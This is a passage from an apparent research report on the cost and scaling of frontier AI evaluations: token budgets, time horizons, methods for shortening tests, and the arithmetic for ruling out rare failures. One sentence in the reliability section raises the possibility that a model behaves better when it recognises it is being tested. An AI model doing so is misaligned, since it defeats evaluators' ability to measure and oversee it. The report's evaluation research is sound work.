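By a rough calculation, METR might otherwise have to pay anywhere from under $2,000 to $400,000 to measure one model's time horizon, which takes about 1,000 runs. The lower figure assumes the average price on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the higher one assumes that each run takes as many tokens as o1 needed for a PaperBench paper. Most of METR's tasks have been much shorter than PaperBench's, but tasks get longer as models improve, so the cost would rise towards the higher figure.

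Free credits make evaluators' budgets a poor guide to the resources they use, and to how fast that use is growing. An evaluator can use ten times as many tokens one year as the last with no change in its recorded spending. But list prices probably overstate what the tokens cost the developer, which may charge customers well above its own computing costs.

The arrangement also leaves the evaluator dependent on the company it evaluates. Outside evaluators can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access, which they cannot buy and which the developer can withdraw. This dependence matters more as tests become more expensive, because an evaluator with a budget of a few million dollars could easily replace $2,000 of free credits but would struggle to replace $400,000 for every model.

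Such gifts can be worth more than the recipient's cash budget. The British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting it with up to £200 million in credits, according to HM Treasury. The laboratory's purpose isn't to evaluate models, but if an evaluator were funded this way and used all its credits, its cash budget would reflect only a third of the resources it used.

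### Evaluation's share of development cost

Without developers' accounts, evaluation's share of the cost of a frontier model can only be a rough estimate. The one below has three parts.

- **Computing:** the developer runs 20 tests at PaperBench's price, eight times each.
- **The developer's staff:** 100 people, about as many as the UK institute's technical staff, work on evaluation at $400,000 each a year, and the developer releases four models a year.
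- **Outside evaluators:** the UK institute, the US centre and METR together spend about $100 million a year, spread over 15 models.

The table takes its development cost from Hugging Face, which puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. That figure is probably too low for a leading model in 2026, and it leaves out research, failed experiments and most salaries. The table therefore also shows the shares for a model that costs $1 billion to develop.

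| Part | Cost per model | Relative to $100 million | Relative to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1.5 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Developer's staff | $10 million | 10% | 1% |
| Outside evaluators | $6.7 million | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Total | $18.2 million | 18% | 1.8% |

The second set of percentages is probably closer to the truth. Even if the developer had three times as many evaluation staff, the total would be only 3.8% of $1 billion. The estimate for outside evaluators is too high in that it counts their entire budgets as evaluation, but too low in that it leaves out free credits and any other outside testers. The cost of development is the largest uncertainty, since it changes the result tenfold.

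Evaluation's share of spending is much smaller than the half of project time that chip verification takes, but a share of money is not directly comparable to a share of time. Computing for training makes up much of the spending, and evaluation's share would be larger if that were left out. The share of engineers who work on evaluation might be several times higher than its share of spending, though still probably far below the three quarters that verification reaches at the peak of a chip project.

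Time gives a closer comparison. If a developer spent six months on each model and then waited one to two weeks for METR to measure its time horizon, the wait would add 4% to 8% to the project. Much other testing happens during development, so it may add work without causing delay.

In some other areas of AI, evaluation already takes more computing than development. The Well is a collection of scientific simulations for testing models that predict physical processes such as fluid flow. Training one such model can take 12 hours on a single processor. The full test trains it 80 times, with five settings on each of 16 datasets, so it can take 960 hours. Evaluating a frontier model takes less computing than developing it mainly because training takes so much, rather than because evaluation takes little.

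A small share means developers could afford much more evaluation. At 1.8% of a $1 billion development cost, evaluation spending would have to grow 55-fold to match development spending. If it doubled every year relative to development, that would take almost six years. Outside evaluators have much less room to increase spending, because their budgets depend on donors and governments rather than on what a model costs to develop. An expense that is minor for a developer could take up a large part of METR's budget.

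But a small share of spending doesn't prove that more evaluation is needed. Spending may be low because a modest amount of testing is enough for the decisions it informs, or because developers don't bear the full consequences of the faults they miss. A chip company that misses a fault may have to pay for new masks, so it has a strong reason to keep checking. An AI developer can often correct a released model at little cost to itself, while its users or the public bear some of the harm.

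Spending a large share of development effort on evaluation would not prove that the evaluation was adequate. Chip verification still takes about half of project time, yet far fewer chips now work the first time.

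## Does a test cost more to run as models become more capable?

A test costs more to run as models become more capable if it is meant to find the limit of what a model can do. More capable models complete longer tasks, which take more tokens, so testing each generation requires a larger computing budget than testing the last. If time horizons double every few months, the tokens needed for the hardest tasks will probably rise at least fivefold a year. Falling prices offset less of this increase than they seem to. In some fields, such as medical advice, longer runs hardly change the result, so the cost per run can stay fixed.

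### Longer tasks take more tokens

The strongest evidence comes from *More compute, more capability*, in which AISI studied 211 software engineering tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of its own. The cybersecurity tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it and compared that number with the time a skilled human takes. The software results come from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cybersecurity results come from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

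In both sets, the fewest tokens needed to complete a task rose with the time humans take to do it. If long tasks used many tokens only because agents repeat work without making progress, the successful runs that used the fewest tokens would show little increase. AISI concludes that the work a task requires sets a minimum number of tokens. The scatter around the trend is large, though, and AISI has tested only these two fields.

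In its post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns against confusing two reasons why models now use more computing per task. Models complete larger tasks, and they may also use more computing on tasks of the same size. AISI's finding is about the first reason. A ten-hour task that takes ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task doesn't mean the model has become less efficient, because a person would also need ten times as long.

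The finding also helps explain why scores keep rising as evaluators allow more tokens. Suppose a task that takes a person time *t* needs at least *c* · *t*^*a* tokens, where *c* and *a* are constants. The longest task within reach of a budget of *B* tokens is then given by

log *t* = (log *B* − log *c*) / *a*

If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets a model complete the same number of additional tasks. AISI had already seen this pattern in March 2026. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling. METR (2026) describes such logarithmic returns as common in studies of test-time compute, although some tasks may show no consistent relationship between budget and success.

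High scores are expensive to reach because success rates rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

### What a fixed budget cuts off

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a run may use. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit allows a full attempt at the short tasks but stops the model before it can finish the longest ones. Those runs count as failures even if the model could have succeeded with more tokens.

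One example is The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. At that limit, every model would have failed, however skilled it was.

AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks at different token budgets. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

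The Last Ones gives a rough rate of 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work (30 million tokens for 20 hours). At that rate, 2.5 million tokens are enough for a 1.7-hour task and 50 million for a 33-hour one. The lower estimate of 2 hours may therefore reflect little more than the token budget. At 50 million tokens, the models' ability is probably the tighter limit, since their horizon was well below 33 hours.

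The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents …* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. These trends cover a short period and few models, so they are a poor basis for long forecasts. But the gap between them means an evaluator who never raises the budget will increasingly underestimate new models.

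The difference arises because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Until late 2025, according to AISI, many models soon got stuck, and a larger budget mostly added cost. Since then, the best models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cybersecurity tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found a similar contrast in software tasks, where small open models solved more tasks as their budgets grew but levelled off at lower scores than strong models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time.

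### How steep is the increase?

AISI describes the relationship between tokens and human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens are proportional to human time raised to that power, a task that takes a person an hour needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute.

But AISI's own illustration implies a much steeper increase. In it, an agent uses thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A thousandfold increase in tokens for a sixtyfold increase in time gives an exponent of ln(1000)/ln(60), or about 1.7. Rounding can't explain the whole difference, because the exponent would still be 1.1 if the one-minute task took 10,000 tokens and the hour-long task only 1 million.

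AISI leaves the full analysis to a forthcoming paper and doesn't state which variable is raised to the power, so the exponent may apply to tokens rather than human time. If human time is proportional to tokens raised to the power 0.7 to 1.0, tokens are proportional to human time raised to the reciprocal power, 1.0 to 1.4. That range is closer to the illustration, though still below 1.7. This reading also fits the effect of the larger budget, because twenty times as many tokens raised the best models' horizon sevenfold, and 20^0.7 is about 8.

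The direct reading still seems more likely. AISI writes that the computing an agent needs scales "in proportion" to human time, and its chart plots tokens against human time. The Last Ones also supports this reading. If an hour-long task takes at least 1 million tokens, 30 million for a 20-hour task implies a scaling exponent of at most 1.1. The effect of the larger budget is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may fail a long task for reasons other than a lack of tokens. In that case, the model's horizon can grow more slowly than the budget under either reading.

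*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found exponents mostly below 1, this time with a clear direction. It compared the tokens a model generated per correct answer with the times of the five fastest humans on mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The prediction was that tokens would grow faster than human time, but most of the fitted exponents showed slower growth. For three of the four strongest models, the entire 90% confidence interval was below 1.

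The discrepancy in AISI's figures may come from how one counts tokens. An agent typically rereads the record of its earlier work at every step. If each step adds the same amount to the record, ten times as many steps mean ten times as many tokens written but nearly a hundred times as many read. This steep growth ends once the agent starts replacing old steps with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's agents do this when the record exceeds 130,000 tokens. A count of all tokens could therefore give an exponent well above 1 for short tasks and close to 1 for long ones. This is only a guess, and in the illustration the increase stays steep all the way to week-long tasks.

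The true exponent could also be higher than the fitted one. AISI can only include tasks that some agent solved, so tasks that need more tokens than any run allowed are missing. Among long tasks, the missing ones probably need the most tokens, so leaving them out flattens the trend. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a series of essays in which the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the dollar cost of agents' tasks may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks, which would put the exponent for spending above 1.

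### What keeping up would cost

Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as they did on average between 2019 and 2025. The hardest tasks that models can complete then become ten times as long each year. If token use grows as task length raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, these tasks need 5 to 10 times as many tokens a year later. If task length instead grows as token use raised to that power, they need 10 to 27 times as many.

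*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes a full cybersecurity evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, for a total of 535 runs and up to 27 billion tokens. In AISI's March tests, runs with the same limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, the whole evaluation would cost about $5,400.

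The table shows how this cost would grow if evaluators lengthened every task in proportion to the time horizon and token prices stayed the same.

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Tokens per task after one year | Cost of the evaluation after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's range, lower end | 0.7 | ×5 | $130,000 |
| AISI's range, upper end | 1.0 | ×10 | $540,000 |
| Lower end, reversed | 1.4 | ×27 | $3.9 million |
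| AISI's illustration | 1.7 | ×50 | $13 million |

A developer that spends $1 billion on a model could afford any of these sums. An outside evaluator such as METR, which spent $8.2 million in 2024, could afford the first for every important model but not the last two.

Lengthening only a few tasks wouldn't save much, because the longest tasks account for most of the cost. For example, if cost is proportional to task length (an exponent of 1), tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours together cost 31 hours' worth of tokens. Adding one 32-hour task more than doubles the total.

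### Why falling prices don't cancel the increase

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is a different measure from the price of a token, so if the hardest tasks need ten times as many tokens each year, dividing 10 by 13 does not show that evaluation is becoming slightly cheaper.

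That division is wrong because the two numbers apply to different models. The cost of reaching a given score falls largely because new, cheaper models reach scores that once required an expensive one. A customer with the same problem as last year can switch to a cheaper model, but an evaluator studying a new frontier model has to run that model, at its own price, on tasks that perhaps no cheaper model can do yet.

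The 13-fold fall also partly reflects models using fewer tokens, mainly on tasks they can already do. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI on six tests. On four of them, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. But most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently.

Testing a new ability means paying the newest model's price per token. If that price fell threefold a year while the number of tokens needed for the hardest tasks grew tenfold, the cost of a test would still rise about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of tokens grew by a factor of 5 to 27, the cost would rise by a factor of 1.7 to 9. The cost would stop rising only if the price per token fell from one frontier model to the next by at least the factor by which token use on the hardest tasks grew. Past prices give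 little reason to expect this, since Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model became more expensive even on unchanged questions.

Retesting an old ability, by contrast, gets cheaper over time. Once a frontier model has completed 14-hour cybersecurity tasks, evaluators will want to know when cheaper models can do the same. At Epoch AI's rate, a year after an evaluation first cost $5,400, it would cost about $400 with a model that had caught up. Evaluators could then afford to check many models and follow how the ability spreads.

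Cheaper tokens can also make an old evaluation inadequate, because more people can afford to use large numbers of them. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what an attacker could achieve by spending $100 on a single attempt. If the price per token falls tenfold, $100 buys ten times as many tokens. The evaluator then has to repeat the test with the larger number, but the run still costs $100.

The best argument that the cost per run can stay fixed applies when a decision about a model depends on what an attacker could do with a certain sum of money. The evaluator then never has to spend more than that sum on a run, however long the tasks become, because a model that needs more money to finish a task isn't yet dangerous in that attacker's hands.

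The difficulty is choosing how much to spend on each run. A human expert paid $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours that The Last Ones takes, so an attacker could spend far more than the $60 maximum of AISI's March runs and still save money by using a model. As models complete longer and more valuable tasks, people would willingly spend more on a run. Evaluators can still use a fixed budget to test what an amateur could do, but not what a government or a large criminal group could do.

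### Where extra computing does not help

The need for larger budgets varies greatly by subject. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five public tests with budgets far above the usual ones. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether, or to what extent, each answer was correct. The table compares scores at the highest usual budget with scores at the larger budget.

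| Test | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
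| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

HealthBench is the clearest case of extra computing making almost no difference. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the budget was raised more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. The models in this test gave medical advice without tools and had no comparable way to check their answers.

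When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts at each HealthBench question and counted only the best answer, the share of answers above a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. But picking the best answer required a grader using criteria written by doctors, which a patient wouldn't have.

The gains in the two software tests were small for a different reason. Their usual budgets were already large, and the new ones were less than twice as high. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gain in mathematics is much less certain than it appears in the table, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

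The evidence from cybersecurity is also mixed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a test of offensive skills. On a test of defensive work, larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement, and the best model cost less to run than some of the others. An evaluator who applied AISI's budgets to every security task would waste much of the money.

A run that uses more tokens isn't necessarily better, even in fields where larger budgets help. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's most expensive run on a software problem typically cost twice as much as its cheapest, and that runs using more tokens did not succeed more often. Agents that are stuck also use tokens. A higher limit helps because it lets slow but successful runs finish, but it also lets hopeless runs continue for longer.

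Very long runs also bring diminishing returns. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 million tokens each for open-ended problems such as making a program run faster. The agents kept improving, but by the end they gained less from continuing than they would have from making fresh attempts. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens did better than one long session or ten short ones.

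Evaluators can keep the budget per run fixed where performance levels off, but they have to run a model past that point to find it. The point can move with the next model, so they need to recheck the budget for each generation. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at higher budgets.

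## Can fewer or shorter runs give the same answer?

Fewer or shorter runs can give the same answer when the aim is to rank models or estimate their scores on familiar tasks. For question-and-answer tests, a hundredth of the usual computing is often enough. Savings on agent tests are usually much smaller, and the methods that achieve them are poorly suited to finding a new ability or a rare dangerous act. The number of runs needed to rule out a rare failure depends on the failure rate evaluators can tolerate, so greater capability raises that number only if it lowers the tolerable rate.

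### Choosing the questions

A test with thousands of questions contains many that add almost no information. Every model may get a question right, or a hundred questions may all separate the same strong models from the same weak ones. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found ways to use this redundancy to shorten tests, and Hugging Face describes the best-known results.

Perlitz and colleagues found that Stanford's HELM benchmark gave nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computation. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, first tests every model using little computation, then uses more only on the models near the top.

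Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cut the general knowledge exam MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that comes from exam design:

1. Researchers collect the past answers of many models to every question.
2. For each question they fit a curve, much like the one behind the time horizon, that relates a model's ability to its chance of answering correctly. The curve shows how hard the question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.
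3. They pick a small set of questions that represents the rest.
4. They give a new model only those questions and infer its score on the whole exam.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the idea to whole tests. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 tests, although only 23% of the possible combinations had a score. Two numbers per model turned out to explain more than 90% of the variation between models. In essence, their method assumes that

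logit(score) ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

where the two *u*'s describe the model and the two *v*'s describe the test. A computer estimates the *v*'s while holding the *u*'s fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the numbers settle. A few scores are then enough to estimate a new model's *u*'s and fill in its missing results.

Predicting a model's remaining scores from five tests gave a median error of 3.9 percentage points. The median error was 4.8 points for 27 newly released models, whose scores were predicted using only data that predated them. These errors are not much larger than the noise in the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different testing software can move it by more than 5. But half of the predictions had errors larger than the median, and an unusual ability would show up in the variation that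 the two numbers don't explain.

### Fewer and shorter agent runs

Agent tests usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, so there is less to cut. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) proposed keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. The reason also comes from item response theory. The information that one attempt gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 for a task that the agent solves half the time, but only about 0.01 for a task that it solves 1% of the time. An evaluator would therefore need about 25 attempts at the harder task to learn as much as from one attempt at the easier one.

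On seven agent tests, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Hugging Face describes the saving as a factor of 2 to 3.5. The rankings stayed largely accurate, even for agents built with software that was missing from the earlier data, but predictions of the scores were much less reliable. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the rule when evaluators need to make claims about absolute capability.

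Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoided running the agent tasks at all. They predicted agent scores from ordinary questions in four steps:

1. They took models that already had scores on an agent test and gave them thousands of cheap questions from 19 other tests.
2. They looked for questions on which the models' results rose and fell with their agent scores, or which captured broad differences between the models.
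3. They chose 100 of these questions and fitted a formula that turns the answers into a predicted agent score.
4. They gave the 100 questions to a model that they had left out of the first three steps, and compared the prediction with its real score.

They repeated this for 14 models and four agent tests. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the method correctly identified the better of two models about 84% of the time. It cost less than 1% as much as running the agent tests. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while most of the cheap questions cost about a cent each.

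To predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, PACE chose 100 questions, 63 of which came from visual puzzles and a test of understanding web pages, even though the benchmark's software repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that frontier models' results differ sharply on those questions, whereas most of the models could already do the direct coding questions. The prediction therefore depends on a correlation between different abilities, which could easily fail to hold for a new model. If a developer trained a model heavily on software but not on images, PACE could underestimate its skill at repairs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error may increase when a new model differs from the ones they used to fit the formula.

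A third approach keeps every task but ends some runs early. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a fault at step 23 of a 45-step run and spent the remaining steps on further testing. Other agents keep retrying the same failed edit. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on more than 21,000 past runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After every step, the classifiers make predictions from signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the software stops the run and records the predicted result.

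On SWE-bench Verified, this saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and changed the share of tasks solved by 1.1 percentage points for the average agent. With a lower confidence threshold, Shi and colleagues could have saved 63% of the steps, but the average error would have risen to 4.1 percentage points.

Early stopping tended to count against the best agents. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the scores of the top three by 0.2 to 1.4 points, while raising the average across all agents by 0.8. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, the top three lost up to 4.6 points in one comparison, against an average loss of 2.0. In that comparison, about one in ten of the runs that the software stopped as failures would have succeeded. The best agents probably lost more because the classifiers learned from weaker agents, which rarely recovered from situations that a stronger agent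 can still get out of. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for frequent checks during development, and full runs for final scores.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators usually decide in advance how often to repeat each question. Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s, lets them decide when to stop as results come in. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that AI evaluators should adopt it. Ranking models, choosing between them and checking progress during training require different amounts of data, so a fixed number of questions is wasteful for some purposes and unreliable for others.

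AISI's version is a free tool called optstop, which Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator sets a target for precision, such as a range 5 percentage points wide.
2. As results arrive, the software calculates a range that should contain the model's true score with 97% probability.
3. It stops repeating a question when the range for that question is narrow enough, and stops the whole test when the range for the overall score is.
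4. It also stops if the range is no longer getting narrower. Otherwise the test runs to its full length.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most of them with 200 questions and ten repeats each. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the score changed by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Savings were largest when graders gave marks on a continuous scale, because a pass or fail contains less information. Tests with fewer repeats, such as METR's with six runs per task, have fewer runs to save.

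AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that early stopping is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. The tool therefore requires a range five times narrower before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In a test on simulated data from a model that succeeded about 1% of the time, the tool without this safeguard stopped after 120 runs and overestimated the success rate fourfold. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and its estimate was close to the true rate.

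However, Pilditch ran that simulation with the safeguard set to switch on below 10%, not the tool's default of 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, so at the default the safeguard might not have switched on in time. Evaluators looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold above 1%.

### Do these methods slow the growth of effort?

Sampling theory gives the best reason to think that evaluation effort can stay fixed. A well-drawn opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one. Similarly, the number of runs needed to estimate a success rate depends on the rate and the precision required, not on the model's capability, so the growth exponent for the number of runs can be zero.

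Reducing the number of runs doesn't reduce the tokens each run takes, which still increase as tasks get longer. A method that removes half of the runs halves the tokens used each year but doesn't change how fast that total grows.

Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty cut the number of tasks by 63% across Ndzomga's seven tests, and early stopping saved up to 26% of the steps. If the two savings multiplied fully, the cost of agent tests would fall by a factor of about 3.6. They would probably save less together, because the outcomes of middling tasks are the hardest to predict. If the hardest tasks needed five to ten times as many tokens each year, the increase would cancel even the full saving within seven to ten months.

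Effort would stay fixed only if the savings grew as models improved. So far they have shrunk as tests have become more realistic. Hugging Face reports reductions of 100 to 200 times for question-and-answer tests and at most 3.5 times for agent tests. It knows of no general way to make similar reductions for tests in which the evaluator has to train a model, such as The Well's scientific simulations.

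PACE is the main exception, because its questions stay short however long the agent tasks become. But fitting its formula requires real agent scores, and Song and colleagues recommend refreshing the set of models from time to time, so someone still has to run the long tasks on some frontier models. The method spreads that effort over many more models, which greatly helps a developer that wants to check hundreds of versions during training but helps much less with the first model of a new generation.

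Sharing results would spread the cost in a similar way. Companies, universities and auditors often pay to run the same tests on the same models. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the compression methods combined. Shared results would also make those methods easier to use. Ndzomga could study agent tests only because two leaderboards, unlike most, publish the outcome of every task.

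### Would a shortened test reveal a new ability?

A model with a new ability is likely to show it first on tasks that earlier models almost never solved. Ndzomga's rule removes those tasks. They add mostly noise to a ranking, and a set of only the hardest tasks ranked agents far worse than a random set did. But for an evaluator who wants early warning, a single success on one of them could be the most important result. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full test after a large jump in capability, but the evaluator needs some sign that a jump has happened.

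The prediction methods have a similar weakness, because they assume that a new model's abilities are related to one another in the same way as those of earlier models. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the broader criticism that benchmark scores are poorly suited to early warning. It argues that evaluators need to know the best an agent can do when it has enough resources to get around incidental failures. Experiments that measure this are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

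Evaluators may not need hundreds of repeats, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a success, an evaluator needs five attempts if the model succeeds half the time and 29 if it succeeds one time in ten. With only six attempts, the evaluator would miss the one-in-ten ability 53% of the time.

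A low-effort compromise would be to shorten the routine part of a test and keep full-length attempts for a few of the hardest tasks. The number of these attempts could stay the same from one model to the next, but they would have to get longer, because the hardest tasks must stay beyond what earlier models could do.

### The minimum number of runs for a rare failure

Showing that a model almost never does something takes far more runs than showing that it can do it. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, where a failure could be any act the evaluator wants to rule out. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that remains possible is given by

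(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The table applies this rule to two kinds of run. A short science question costs roughly one cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI's long cybersecurity runs cost $10 on average.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure | Cost at 1 cent per run | Cost at $10 per run |
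|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |

None of the shortcuts above removes this minimum. A test that stops after 120 clean runs rules out only failure rates above 2.5%. A predicted score with an average error of 3.8 points is too imprecise to estimate a failure rate of 0.1%.

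The run counts in the table are also minimums because a single failure raises the number required. An evaluator who sees one failure needs about 4,700 runs, instead of 3,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 3,000 runs on average is well below that rate, but has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

Chip engineers benefit from the same arithmetic because their runs take little compute. If the 40 billion random cycles that Motorola ran without finding a bug had been independent, they would have ruled out any bug that appears more often than about once in 13 billion cycles. That many cycles would still not have been enough to catch the Pentium 4's multiplication error.

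Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, however capable the model is. The number rises only if the tolerable failure rate falls, which could happen because a more capable model does more harm each time it fails or because more people use it. If people use a model *N* times a year and society can tolerate *F* failures a year, the tolerable rate is *F*/*N* and the number of clean runs needed is 3*N*/*F*. Ten times as much use then requires ten times as many runs, even if the model has not changed.

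Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by testing where failures are most likely. Suppose a certain failure is possible only when an agent finds a password it should not use, and that an agent finds such a password in one task out of 1,000. If the evaluator sets up that situation in every run, 3,000 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 within the situation, and therefore above 1 in a million overall. Reaching the same overall limit with ordinary tasks would take 3 million runs. Chip engineers similarly direct simulations at conditions that have not yet occurred. The reduction depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how often they arise. An evaluator who overlooks a dangerous situation learns nothing about it from the other runs.

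The rule also assumes that test runs resemble real use. Asking the same question 3,000 times gives a good estimate only for that question. The calculation also fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

### What reliability costs

Most published agent scores come from a single run of each task, which cannot show whether an agent would succeed again. But running each task eight times would have raised the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and Hugging Face calculates that doing so would raise the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench above $75,000.

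Repeating each task can change the conclusion considerably. On TAU-bench, the customer service test, an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs of a task. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of them. The actual score is much higher because the agent is dependable on some tasks and fails some or all of the time on others, which a single run of each task can't reveal.

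Running each task eight times multiplies the effort of evaluation by eight at any level of capability, so it doesn't make that effort grow faster as models improve. Evaluators can save some of the effort by repeating only the tasks whose results vary. They also need to choose a measure that fits the decision. A company that wants to rely on an agent needs to know how often all eight attempts succeed, while someone worried about misuse needs to know how often at least one does.

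Measuring high reliability takes more tasks as well as more repeats. METR's figure of about 300 tasks per length band for a 99% time horizon matches the rule above, since 3/0.01 is 300. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind that the model would fail in real use.

The tasks must also be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR's method would put every model's 99% time horizon at zero. The number of tasks per band doesn't depend on capability, but as time horizons rise, evaluators eventually need another band of 300 longer tasks, which someone has to write and check.

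## Does the supply of human experts set the limit?

The supply of human experts limits evaluation mainly where evaluators measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The expert labour needed then grows in proportion to task length. A frontier developer could easily pay for it, but more money wouldn't let one person finish a month-long task in a week. Evaluators have so far avoided most of this labour by estimating times, which harms the results less than one might expect. They can also use tasks whose answers can be checked by a computer or against later events, but much of the work that matters for safety can't be checked this way.

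### How METR's task suite ran short

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour and most of the tasks took contractors up to eight hours, so models had plenty of room to improve. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

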